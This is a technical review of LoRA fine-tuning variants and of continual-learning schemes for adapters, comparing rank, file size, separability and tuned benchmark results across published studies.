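The simplest variants leave the form of LoRA's update alone. Rank-stabilized LoRA (rsLoRA) changes only the scaling factor:

W' = W + (α/√r)BA

With α = 32 at rank 256, this has the same effect as setting α to 512 in ordinary LoRA.

LoRA+ trains B with a higher learning rate than A:

η_B = λη_A, with λ > 1

This lets a developer set the adapter's initial speed and the timescale of A independently, although changing α and the starting size of A can do the same with a single learning rate. Neither variant affects the maximum rank, the file size or how easily a developer can remove the adapter.

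Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, changed the starting point. They split W into its r strongest singular pieces, written as a product B₀A₀, and a remainder W_res. Training starts from B₀ and A₀ and changes them to B and A, while the remainder stays frozen:

W' = W_res + BA

The frozen part is no longer the original matrix. A server that holds the original weights therefore can't simply add BA to them, and an ordinary LoRA adapter won't work correctly on W_res. Meng and colleagues solve this by rewriting the update as a difference from W:

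ΔW = BA − B₀A₀

The update BA − B₀A₀ is the sum of two rank-r products, so its rank is at most 2r. Placing B and B₀ side by side, and A above −A₀, gives an ordinary LoRA adapter that works on the original weights. A rank-16 PiSSA adapter becomes a rank-32 LoRA adapter of 160 MB, which a developer can switch on and off like any other.

The rewriting is not exact for the quantized version of PiSSA, which stores the frozen remainder at 4 bits per weight. Rounding W_res produces different errors from rounding W, and the difference between those errors generally has high rank. A server with a 4-bit copy of the original model would therefore run a slightly different model from the one the developer trained.

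### Direction and magnitude

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, separated the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction. LoRA changes the directions, and a vector m of trained numbers sets the lengths:

W' = m · (W + sBA) / ‖W + sBA‖

Here s is LoRA's scaling factor. The division gives each column length 1, and m then rescales it. Initially, m contains the original column lengths, so W' equals W.

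The idea for DoRA came from measurements on a model that processes images and text. With LoRA, larger changes in the direction of weight vectors went with larger changes in their length. With full fine-tuning, the relationship was slightly negative. Liu and colleagues suspected that LoRA has trouble making a large change in either direction or length while changing the other only a little, and DoRA reproduced the negative relationship. They also reported gains over LoRA on commonsense questions of 3.7 points for LLaMA-7B, 1.0 for LLaMA-13B and 4.4 for LLaMA3-8B. The resemblance to full fine-tuning does not by itself show what caused those gains.

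DoRA can reach full rank with hardly any extra parameters. If D is the diagonal matrix of the column-scaling factors, the formula becomes:

ΔW = W(D − I) + sBAD

The second term has rank r at most, but the first can have the full rank of W, because it changes the length of every column. This high-rank change is still narrow, since it has only one free number per column. *ChainDoRA* (2026) counts DoRA's parameters as LoRA's two matrices plus the magnitude vector. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers plus 4,096.

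A server can run DoRA unmerged by rescaling each request's input with D, then using the shared base weights and the adapter as usual. Simpler software may use much more memory. *CrossVLA* (2026) describes an implementation that builds the whole updated matrix each time the model runs. With that implementation, DoRA used 26.2 GB of GPU memory on a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, compared with 17.9 GB for LoRA, although DoRA had only 1.6% more trained parameters. Two DoRA adapters also can't simply be added together, because the column lengths depend on the sum of both updates.

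### High rank from few parameters

A matrix can have high rank with few parameters. In a Kronecker product, each entry of one small matrix multiplies a complete copy of another. Two 64 by 64 matrices contain 8,192 numbers in total, and their Kronecker product is a 4096 by 4096 matrix that can have full rank. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for a matrix of that size also has 8,192 parameters. But Li and colleagues explain in their survey that a single Kronecker product can represent only some of the matrices of a given rank. Raising the rank this way changes the structure of the update but doesn't add parameters for storing information.

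Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MoRA*, replaced LoRA's two thin matrices with one square matrix M:

ΔW·x = expand(M · compress(x))

M is square, with √((d + k)r) rows and columns, so it has the same number of parameters as LoRA at rank r. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, M is 256 by 256. Fixed rules shorten the input to fit M and lengthen M's output.

In one version of MoRA, the compression rule adds up groups of 16 inputs, and the update has rank at most 256. In the version for small adapters, the rule cuts the input into 16 pieces, gives each piece a different fixed rotation and applies the same M to all of them. The update then consists of 16 rotated copies of M along the diagonal, so it can reach full rank, but each piece of the output depends on only one piece of the input. In both versions, the update can stay separate from the base weights or be merged into them.

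Jiang and colleagues tested MoRA by training Llama-2-7B to memorize 10,000 pairs of random identifiers. After 900 steps, MoRA at rank 8 reproduced all the characters correctly, while LoRA at rank 8 reproduced 54%. Full fine-tuning needed 500 steps to do the same as MoRA at rank 8, as did MoRA with as many parameters as rank-256 LoRA.

They present this as evidence that low rank limits memorization, but LoRA probably didn't run out of capacity. Each identifier contains at most 128 bits, so the whole set is at most about 1.3 megabits, and LoRA's roughly 20 million parameters could store about 40 megabits at 2 bits each. LoRA was also still improving, since its score had risen from 11% to 54% in the previous 200 steps. The result shows that MoRA learned faster, which is still useful.

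The same study compared several variants on continued pretraining. Full fine-tuning scored 56.4 on biomedical tasks and 69.6 on financial ones.

| Method | Biomedicine, rank 8 | Biomedicine, rank 256 | Finance, rank 8 | Finance, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.3 | 54.1 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| LoRA+ | 52.2 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| DoRA | 52.5 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 66.0 |
| ReLoRA | 46.3 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 57.9 |
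| MoRA | 53.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

MoRA did best in every column. On finance, its rank-8 version nearly matched LoRA at rank 256 with 1/32 of the parameters. It had no such advantage on mathematics instructions, where it scored 19.2 on the MATH problems and LoRA at rank 256 scored 19.9. This fits the idea that high-rank updates matter most in continued pretraining, although MoRA still trailed full fine-tuning there.

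HiRA obtains its high rank from the base model. It multiplies each entry of BA by the corresponding entry of W:

ΔW = W ⊙ (BA)

The rank of HiRA's update can reach r times the rank of W, up to full rank. But the updates HiRA can express depend on W. In an extreme example from Li and colleagues, W is an identity matrix and HiRA can change only its diagonal. The adapter file is the same size as LoRA's because, as *ABBA-Adapters* (2025) points out, the server already has W. Any other fixed matrix would have to be stored separately.

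Each of the r pieces of BA in HiRA turns into a rescaled copy of the whole matrix W, so running a rank-16 adapter unmerged takes 16 extra multiplications by W, or enough memory to build its dense update. A developer can remove the adapter easily but can't run many such adapters together without a lot of extra compute or memory.

FedPara, a related method, multiplies two low-rank products entry by entry and can reach rank r². Li and colleagues show how to rewrite the result as two ordinary thin matrices, one with r² columns and the other with r² rows. Two rank-8 products have as many parameters as a rank-16 LoRA adapter and expand into a rank-64 adapter that standard LoRA software can run. The disadvantage is that four matrices multiplied together are harder to optimize than two.

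QuanTA builds the update from several small tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. In the form that Kazakov and Javat give, a position in a 4096-number list becomes three coordinates, each with 16 possible values. One tensor handles each coordinate:

ΔW(i, j) = Σ C₁(i₁, j₁) C₂(i₂, j₂) C₃(i₃, j₃)

The sum runs over extra indices that link neighbouring tensors. If it had only one term, with two tensors instead of three, it would be the Kronecker product described above. More terms let the update represent more matrices, and the update can have full rank. On Qwen3-8B, the two versions of QuanTA in the study had 7.7 and 35.3 million parameters, while rank-16 LoRA had 43.6 million. QuanTA's update can stay separate from the base weights, but a server then needs software that can apply the small tensors.

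### Repeated merging and low-rank gradients

ReLoRA trains an ordinary adapter, merges it into the weights, starts a new one and repeats the process:

W' = W + s(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ)

After n rounds, the total change can have rank nr, although training never needs memory for more than one rank-r adapter at a time. If the developer saves every pair before merging, the sum is an ordinary adapter of rank nr. Sixteen rounds at rank 16 produce a rank-256 adapter of about 1.3 GB. If the developer discards the pairs, the only record of the update is the 14 GB difference between the original and final weights.

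ReLoRA had the lowest score in every column of the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, possibly because every new B starts at zero, so each round repeats the slow beginning of a LoRA run. ReLoRA's rounds all train on the same dataset, whereas successive updates after deployment each train on new data.

GaLore limits the gradients instead of the weights. At each step, it projects the gradient G onto r directions, lets the optimizer work in that smaller space and converts the result back into a change to the full matrix:

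R = PᵀG

W ← W − ηP · Adam(R)

GaLore's matrix P contains r directions in which the gradient was recently strong, and the training program recomputes it at intervals. Each step has rank at most r, but steps from different intervals can point in different directions, so the total change can have full rank. The optimizer needs much less memory than in ordinary full fine-tuning, but the result is a dense model, so the update is no smaller to store and no easier to separate from the base model.

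The table compares the methods on Llama-2-7B, using rank 16 or the equivalent number of parameters. QuanTA's file sizes are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Highest possible rank of ΔW | File size | Running unmerged beside other adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rsLoRA, LoRA+ | 16 | 80 MB | Yes |
| PiSSA | 32 | 160 MB | Yes, after conversion to LoRA |
| DoRA | Full | about 82 MB | Yes, with added scaling |
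| MoRA | Full in the small-adapter version | 80 MB | Yes, with its own software |
| HiRA | Full | 80 MB | Possible but expensive |
| QuanTA | Full | 15 or 71 MB | Yes, with its own software |
| ReLoRA | 16 per round | 80 MB per round | Yes, if every round is on file |
| GaLore | Full | 14 GB | Only as a dense difference |

Switching off any of these updates restores the model exactly if the server still holds the original weights.

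### Compressing a dense difference

A developer can also train every weight and compress ΔW afterwards. *BitDelta* (2024) keeps only the sign of each entry, with one scale for the whole matrix:

ΔW ≈ c · sign(ΔW)

The scale c starts as the average absolute value of the entries. A short second training stage then adjusts the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fully fine-tuned one. At one bit per weight, the 14 GB difference shrinks to about 0.9 GB, which is still 11 times the size of a rank-16 adapter.

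This approximation is crude. If the entries of the difference follow a normal distribution, the error contains 36% of the difference's squared norm. *BitDelta* nevertheless reported very little loss of accuracy on fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models with up to 70 billion weights. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) stores the strongest singular directions of the difference with more bits and the weaker ones with fewer. It reported clearly better results than one-bit compression on models for mathematics, code and chat, so the loss from keeping only signs does matter on some tasks.

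Low-rank compression would suit existing LoRA software best, but it works poorly for some dense updates. Biderman and colleagues found that after continued pretraining on code, the change to one matrix needed a rank above 1,500 to capture 90% of its variance. At rank 1,500, the two thin matrices for a 4096 by 4096 matrix contain 12.3 million numbers, 73% as many as the dense difference, so compression would save about a quarter of the storage and lose about a tenth of the variance.

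RL updates look much easier to compress, since Akgül and colleagues imitated RL-trained models with rank-32 adapters. A developer could use the same method to turn a dense RL update into a small, separable file. This requires further training, and the adapter might not reproduce the RL-trained model's behavior outside the prompts used to train and test it.

Compression affects the update's accuracy, but a server that stores W and the compressed difference separately can still remove the update and return to W exactly. The developer should test the compressed version before release, since users will get that version.

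### How much of the rank training uses

An adapter's highest possible rank is a poor guide to how widely training spreads the change across directions. Li and colleagues report the stable rank of adapters on Llama-2-7B trained for commonsense reasoning. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, so weak directions add little to it. LoRA adapters with a nominal rank of 32 had a stable rank close to 1. PoLAR, a variant that keeps the adapter's directions nearly at right angles to one another, used more of the available rank.

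Kazakov and Javat saw a similar pattern in RL with a different measure:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the squared singular values that belongs to direction i. A matrix with n equally strong directions has an effective rank of n. LoRA adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256 had average effective ranks of 4.7, 13.8 and 18.0. DoRA and QuanTA had much higher values, and full fine-tuning fell between LoRA and these two. DoRA's value is probably high partly because it rescales the columns of W, which spreads a change over many directions.

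Spreading an update more widely does not necessarily improve it. In *ReGRA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-16 adapter, decomposed its update and tested the model with only the strongest components. Accuracy was highest with three components and fell when the rest were added.

They responded by training two rank-8 adapters in turn. The second starts from directions that the first did not cover and where the gradient is still strong. On eight language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-Base, the pair averaged 84.7, compared with 84.0 for ordinary LoRA at rank 16. The lead was about the same on RoBERTa-Large. This is a small gain on old models, but it suggests that how training uses the available rank can matter as much as the rank limit itself. Both updates are ordinary LoRA products, so a developer can store them together as one rank-16 adapter.

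### Claimed gains after tuning

Most of the evidence for LoRA variants comes from comparisons at a fixed learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 presented results at a single rate. Only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together.

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PiSSA and with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics examples, using a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The model then solved 53.1% of the GSM8K problems with PiSSA and 42.3% with LoRA, while full fine-tuning reached 49.1%. This learning rate is typical for full fine-tuning but far too low for ordinary LoRA, so the comparison between PiSSA and LoRA is misleading.

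Lee and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison over a wide range of learning rates. The table shows some of their results for Gemma-3-1B, with rank 128 and a batch size of 128. Each score is the average of three runs on mathematics problems.

| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0% | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 18.6% | 18.3% | 20.7% |
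| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 20.3% | 20.3% | 16.9% |

PiSSA leads LoRA by almost 5 points at the learning rate from the PiSSA experiments, but trails it by more than 3 at the highest rate in the table. When each method uses its best rate, PiSSA's lead is 0.3 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs. DoRA and LoRA have nearly the same scores throughout.

Lee and colleagues explain PiSSA's lower best learning rate by its higher curvature, meaning that the gradient changes more quickly as the trained parameters move. In their theory, the best rate should fall roughly in proportion as the strongest curvature rises. At the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's strongest curvature was about 10 times LoRA's, and its best rate was 10 times lower. PiSSA starts with two large matrices, so a small step in either changes their product substantially. The rule is only approximate, since two other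 variants had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

Lee and colleagues tested nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B and four, including PiSSA and DoRA, on three larger models. The training tasks covered mathematics, code, commonsense questions and instruction following. The next table gives the difference between the best and worst methods after tuning, with ordinary LoRA included.

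| Model and task | Range of best scores |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 0.84 points |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 0.52 points |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 0.43 points |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 1.75 points |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 1.81 points |

These figures are for rank 128. Across ranks 4 to 256 on Gemma-3-1B, the largest range was 1.67 points on mathematics and 2.15 on code. DoRA's largest gains over LoRA were at rank 8: 1.1 points on mathematics and just under 1 on code. PiSSA did worse than LoRA at low ranks and slightly better from rank 128 up. A developer could reasonably choose DoRA for a very small adapter, but differences this small would rarely justify software that is harder to run.

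Neither DoRA nor PiSSA beat LoRA's average in the *ReGRA* experiments on RoBERTa-Base, either. DoRA at rank 8 averaged 83.2, the same as LoRA, and PiSSA averaged 82.8. Ordinary changes to the setup can also have larger effects than the choice of variant. When Meng and colleagues switched full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B to a higher-precision number format, its GSM8K score rose from 63.2% to 68.3%. The same switch lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 82.0% to 75.4%.

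The tuned comparison by Lee and colleagues provides the least evidence on high-rank variants, which have the strongest rationale. It includes RandLoRA, which can produce full-rank updates, but not MoRA, HiRA, QuanTA, ReLoRA or GaLore. All its tasks use supervised examples, and earlier experiments suggest that ordinary LoRA at high rank has enough capacity for datasets of that size. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens, where full fine-tuning has its clearest advantage, would be a better test of high-rank variants. Lee and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so their results don't rule out that a variant reduces forgetting. They cite LoRA-One, which starts from the strongest directions of the gradient and reportedly kept a lead of about 2% over LoRA even after a search over learning rates.

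### Stability in reinforcement learning

A variant with the same best score as LoRA could still be useful if it works over a wider range of settings, because RL runs are expensive and many developers can't afford to repeat one at ten learning rates. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, DoRA and QuanTA kept learning under conditions where high-rank LoRA failed.

The case for DoRA is weaker than this suggests, because low-rank LoRA also worked. As batch size grew, DoRA at rank 16 lost about as much accuracy as LoRA at rank 8. The results show little difference in stability between the two at similar ranks.

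The evidence for QuanTA is better, since it still scored 65.8% at the largest batch size with fewer parameters than rank-16 LoRA. High effective rank alone can't explain this advantage, because DoRA's was also high, and a LoRA adapter that failed had a higher effective rank than one that worked.

All these runs used one learning rate, so QuanTA may just have learned faster at that rate, as PiSSA did in the supervised experiments. Tuning the learning rate separately for rank-8 LoRA and QuanTA at the largest batch size would show whether QuanTA has a lasting advantage or one that depends on the settings Kazakov and Javat chose.

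## Many adapters in sequence on one model

A developer may want to update a deployed model every week as new facts, tools and errors appear. Researchers call this repeated updating continual learning. A series of updates is harder to manage than a single one because each new update can damage both what the model learned from earlier updates and the base model's abilities, and saved adapters take up more and more space.

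### Five ways to handle successive updates

A developer can merge each adapter into the weights and train a new one on the result, as in ReLoRA but with new data each time. The total change can exceed rank r, but training starts slowly in every round. The model may also lose what it learned earlier, because each later adapter t adds s·B_tA_t·x to the layer's output for an input x from an earlier task, where s is LoRA's scaling factor, even if the adapter's training data was unrelated to that task. After merging, the developer can separate the updates only if they saved each pair of matrices.

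Another option is to leave the adapters unmerged and add up their outputs. If each new adapter trains with the earlier ones switched on, the model behaves as if the developer had merged them, apart from rounding, so keeping them separate does not by itself reduce forgetting. It does make the latest adapter easy to remove, but removing an earlier one causes the same problem as with successive dense updates, because the later ones depend on it. Training every adapter on the original base model avoids this dependence, but then no adapter has learned to work alongside the others, and their side effects can add up.

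With routing, the developer also trains each adapter on the original base, but the server uses only one for each request. The old adapters never change, so the system forgets nothing as long as the router picks the right one, and the developer can remove any adapter without affecting the rest. But the system learns less, because an adapter cannot build on what the others have learned, and a question that needs information from two updates gets only one. The router also has to recognize each new kind of request, and it can choose the wrong adapter. Routing suits separate customers or subjects better than weekly news, because a question rarely indicates which week's adapter holds the answer.

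A developer can also keep training a single adapter. The file stays the same size and the server needs no router, but all the updates share one fixed capacity, and new training overwrites the numbers that encode earlier updates. With saved copies, the developer can return to any earlier version but can't remove one update from the middle of the series.

The last option is to train a new adapter from the base on all the data so far. This should retain the most, because old and new examples are mixed together. The developer can remove one week's influence completely by retraining without that week's data, but can't simply subtract that week's update. This method requires more training and keeping all the old data, which may not be possible if the data are private. With equal weekly datasets, a year of weekly retraining processes 1,378 weeks' worth of data, while the other methods process 52.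 The adapter must also be large enough for the whole collection. If it can store 2 bits per parameter and needs to store 1 bit per token, a rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-7B would be full after a year of only 1.5 million tokens a week.

### How rank and storage grow

The sum of T adapters of rank r has rank at most Tr. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, each rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, so 128 of them have 16,777,216, as many as the matrix itself. Their sum has rank at most 2,048, half the maximum. A developer who has more than 128 adapters and doesn't need the individual updates would save space by storing their sum as one dense matrix.

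On Llama-2-7B, weekly rank-16 updates to all linear layers add up to about 2.1 billion parameters in a year, or 4.2 GB of files. The combined change to each matrix can have rank up to 832. After a little over three years, the adapters would have as many parameters as the model. Weekly rank-1 updates would add about 130 million parameters a year.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2025), in *Write small, learn forever*, proposed such a stream of rank-1 updates, merged into a model on the same GPUs that serve it. They argue that the restriction is only momentary, because successive updates point in new directions. As a measure of this they use the stable rank, which ignores weak directions, and give this approximate lower bound after T updates:

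stable rank ≳ T / (1 + ρ(T − 1))

Here ρ is the largest overlap between any two updates, measured as the inner product of the two matrices after scaling each to unit length. With ρ = 0.01, a year of weekly updates would have a stable rank of at least 34, and with ρ = 0.1 at least 8.5. However, a small ρ doesn't guarantee this growth, because the rank grows only if both the input and output directions vary. If all the updates change the output in the same direction but respond to input directions at right angles to one another, every overlap is zero but the sum has rank 1.

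Frequent merging also causes practical problems. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and if these carry over to a new adapter, they push it in the same direction as the previous one. If the server stores its weights at reduced precision, the developer has to convert them to higher precision, add the update and round them again, or collect updates in a more precise buffer. In RL, if the developer merges an adapter while the model is still producing answers, one batch will contain answers from different versions of the model, and the training has to correct for this.

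O'Neill and colleagues suggest saving the most recent updates so that a developer can reverse a bad merge. They add that their proposal would probably work only for a narrow, stable task, and that they are no longer sure LoRA is the right approach to continual learning.

### Six tasks on RoBERTa

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested merging by training RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks in sequence: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting duplicate questions, rating sentiment, answering questions about social situations, resolving pronouns and checking claims against evidence. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. They then tested the model on all six tasks, retraining only the small output layer before each test.

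Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task right after training on it. As the models trained on more tasks, their performance on earlier ones fell much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This happened at every LoRA rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each merged adapter also added intruder dimensions, which are strong directions unlike any in the original weights. Full fine-tuning preserved most of the original structure.

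Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the accumulated intruders. Their earlier experiments on single updates support this, since scaling intruders down reduced forgetting, but in the sequential experiment they only counted the intruders. Repeating the six tasks while scaling down each adapter's intruders before merging it would test the explanation.

RoBERTa-Base is a small encoder with about 125 million weights, so the result may not hold for large models that generate text. It is also not evidence against adapters that a server keeps separate and runs one at a time. Shuttleworth and colleagues take it as a reason to use many adapters without combining them.

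### Up to 15 tasks on T5

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared most of the five schemes on T5-large, an older model that reads a text and writes a short answer. One test used a short sequence of topic and review classification tasks, and the other used 15 datasets. The table gives accuracy after training on the last task, averaged over all tasks and three task orders. The paper's own method, O-LoRA, adds a new adapter for each task and penalizes overlap with the earlier ones.

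| Training on T5-large | Short sequence | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one task after another | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| One adapter trained throughout | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| A new adapter for each task, summed | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| A separate model for each task | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Continually training one adapter on 15 tasks led to a score of 1.6%. This is far below random guessing, since many of the tasks have only two or three possible answers. The model was therefore probably writing labels from other tasks, and it may have forgotten which answers were required more than how to tell the texts apart.

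Separate models did best on the long sequence, but routing among them would do as well only if the router never made a mistake. On the short sequence, the separate models did worse than both joint training and O-LoRA, probably because training on one task helps with related ones.

Adapters summed in this way should behave like merged ones, and here they did far better than full fine-tuning, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite. The difference in testing may explain much of this. Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained the output layer, which shows whether the model still represents the information needed for a task, so a model that had only started using the wrong labels would not score lower. T5 had to produce the right label without this retraining. The 15-task runs were also very short, at about 16 updates per task (1,000 examples, one pass, batch size 64).

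The ranking of the schemes also changes between models. When Wang and colleagues ran one order of the short sequence on LLaMA-7B, continued training without their penalty scored 46.7%, adding a new adapter for each task scored 33.1%, and O-LoRA scored 76.8%. O-LoRA also preserved more general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 37.5% before the sequence to 33.6% after it, while the other two models fell to 23.3% and 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

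### Keeping adapters at right angles

O-LoRA freezes the old adapters and adds a term to the loss for the new one. In the version that O'Neill and colleagues later tested, the term for adapter t is:

λ · Σ ‖AᵢA_tᵀ‖²

The sum covers all earlier adapters i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of AᵢA_tᵀ is the dot product of one input direction from an old adapter and one from the new adapter. If every entry is zero, the two adapters respond to input directions at right angles to each other. The formula Wang and colleagues published applies the same idea to the output side. A matrix with 4096 input directions has room for 256 rank-16 adapters at right angles to one another, enough for about five years of weekly updates.

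This condition does not guarantee that a new adapter won't affect old tasks. An input from an old task also has components that the old adapter ignored, and the new adapter may respond to those. The penalty strength is also hard to choose. Wang and colleagues set it separately for each task in the long sequences, and in one order made it ten times stronger for the last four tasks. A developer who doesn't know which updates are coming can't tune it this way.

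In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from O-LoRA's penalty on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They taught it 20 invented facts one after another, with a new rank-16 adapter for each, and then asked questions that required it to use the first 19. The model answered 45.6% correctly when they merged every adapter, 44.4% when they summed the adapters without a penalty, and 46.7% with O-LoRA. The comparison between merging and summing is approximate because the merged adapters covered all the main matrices, while the others covered only the query and value matrices.

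The penalty reduced the overlap between the adapters' input directions from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Even without the penalty, the overlap was close to the average for two random sets of 16 directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional input space, which is 16/2560, or about 0.006. The model still forgot more than half of what the questions tested, so overlap between input directions can't be the main cause of forgetting in this experiment.

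InfLoRA instead uses a singular value decomposition of the layer's inputs to set aside directions for each task in advance, according to *SafeAnchor* (2026). This is a more direct way to find directions that old tasks don't use, but *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that InfLoRA was tested mainly on images. *SafeAnchor* uses a similar constraint to protect safety training. It identifies the adapter directions that matter most for safe behavior, keeps later updates away from them, and retrains on safety data if the model's behavior gets worse.

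Keeping tasks strictly apart also prevents them from helping one another. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) argues that this does more harm the more similar the tasks are, and its method restricts only the directions most likely to cause interference. Weekly updates to one product are likely to be similar, so strict separation may suit them poorly. SD-LoRA also allows reuse, by freezing the earlier adapters' directions but still adjusting their strengths.

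### Routing and grouping adapters

Several newer methods choose among small pieces of an update instead of adding everything together. *Little by Little* (2025) splits each adapter into rank-1 pieces and uses only a small, fixed number of them for each input. On the 15-task T5 sequence, it reports a higher average than earlier methods, including O-LoRA (68.8%), and comes close to joint training. *TreeLoRA* (2025) organizes tasks in a tree by how similar their gradients are. Over 15 tasks on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lost 6.4 percentage points on earlier tasks, compared with 11.0 for the next best method. It also trained about 1.5 times as fast as O-LoRA.

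*Latent-LoRA* (2026) makes each update much smaller. All tasks share two frozen matrices, U and V, and each task trains only a small square matrix R between them:

ΔW_t = U R_t Vᵀ

At rank 16, R has 256 numbers, compared with 131,072 for an ordinary adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so each added update takes very little storage. But the sum of any number of these updates has rank 16 at most, because they all use the same U and V. In *Write small, learn forever*, O'Neill and colleagues raised this objection to LoRA-XS, which has the same structure, and reported that it had not worked well for them. *Latent-LoRA* uses routing as well as a penalty on overlap, so the model does not have to fit every task into one sum.

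*GLAM* (2025) merges related adapters into at most M groups of rank r, so the total rank never exceeds Mr, no matter how many tasks follow. The developer can then switch off a whole group but not a single update within it.

### The effect of training data on retention

The way a developer writes the training examples can matter more than the choice between merging and summing. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the 20-fact sequence with two kinds of data. One contained the same statement of each fact in two formats, and the other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After all 20 updates, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts with the repeated statements and 46% with the varied examples. On another set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

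Most of the difference came from the later updates. In a separate test, the model learned one fact and then ten more. When the ten later facts were taught with repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact. When they were taught with varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. Changing the data for the first fact had no clear effect. The repeated statements also moved the weights further in the same number of steps, so the varied examples may have helped partly by producing smaller updates.

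When the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, the statement's log-probability typically kept 69% of its original rise. About two-thirds of the model's wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The later updates apparently made the model answer with recent facts without fully erasing the older ones.

Even with varied examples, 20 single-fact updates lowered the score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following formats from 81.0% to 62.3%. By default, each update took only 24 steps with one example per step. A developer would probably do better to train on many facts at once, though this experiment didn't compare the two approaches.

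### Sequences longer than 20 updates

These language-model tests end at 15 tasks or 20 facts, fewer than the number of weekly updates in half a year. Most tests of longer sequences are in image recognition. *GLAM* reports results on 50 tasks for several methods, including SD-LoRA. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, SD-LoRA averaged 71.6%, compared with 50.3% for training without protection and 83.1% for joint training. On CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, the scores were 45.2%, 12.0% and 78.6%.

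Retraining from the base on all the data can still give poor results if the adapter or its settings are unsuitable. On the birds, a LoRA adapter trained jointly on all the species averaged only 37.5%, less than SD-LoRA achieved in sequence, although joint LoRA did best of all on CIFAR-100, at 86.6%.

*GLAM* also performed well on 100 tasks, and *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) extends routing to more than 300. The 300-task method adds a module for every task, so its size still grows in proportion to the number of updates. These tests show that routing and grouping can work over long sequences, but each task is small. Splitting 200 classes into 100 tasks leaves two per task, which is much less to learn than a week of new facts and corrections.

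### Reinforcement learning in sequence

In Chen and colleagues' single-update experiments, RL damaged a model's existing abilities less than supervised training did, so it might also cause less forgetting over a long sequence of tasks. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, tested this on models that control a simulated robot arm from images and written instructions. They trained the models with GRPO and LoRA on one task after another and added no method for preventing forgetting. The table gives average success on three groups of tasks at the end of training.

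| Task group | Before training | LoRA in sequence | Separate parameters for each task | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Objects | 55.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| Long tasks | 83.0% | 89.8% | 88.4% | 90.5% |

Average success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 point, and it rose on the long tasks. Retention also remained high in a sequence of 30 tasks. Using separate parameters for each task prevented forgetting completely but gave slightly lower scores, because learning one task could not improve performance on another. Hu, Shim and colleagues closed the largest gap to joint training by training longer on the weakest task.

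They also report that LoRA was essential. Without it, average success on the spatial tasks ended at 7.3%, and performance on earlier tasks fell by 40.9 points. But the untrained model scored 56.9%, so the training itself had gone wrong. The weight change, measured by the sum of its singular values, was nine times as large as with LoRA. Full fine-tuning usually needs about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate, so a lower rate might have prevented the collapse. A rank-512 adapter changed the weights in nearly as many directions as full fine-tuning did and lost only 0.6 points, so the protection did not come from low rank.

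RL on a sequence of tasks does cause forgetting when the tasks are less alike. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent datasets ranging from medical questions to navigation. With GRPO, accuracy averaged 59.3% when measured on each task right after training on it, but 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With GSPO, a related algorithm, it fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. With supervised full fine-tuning, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

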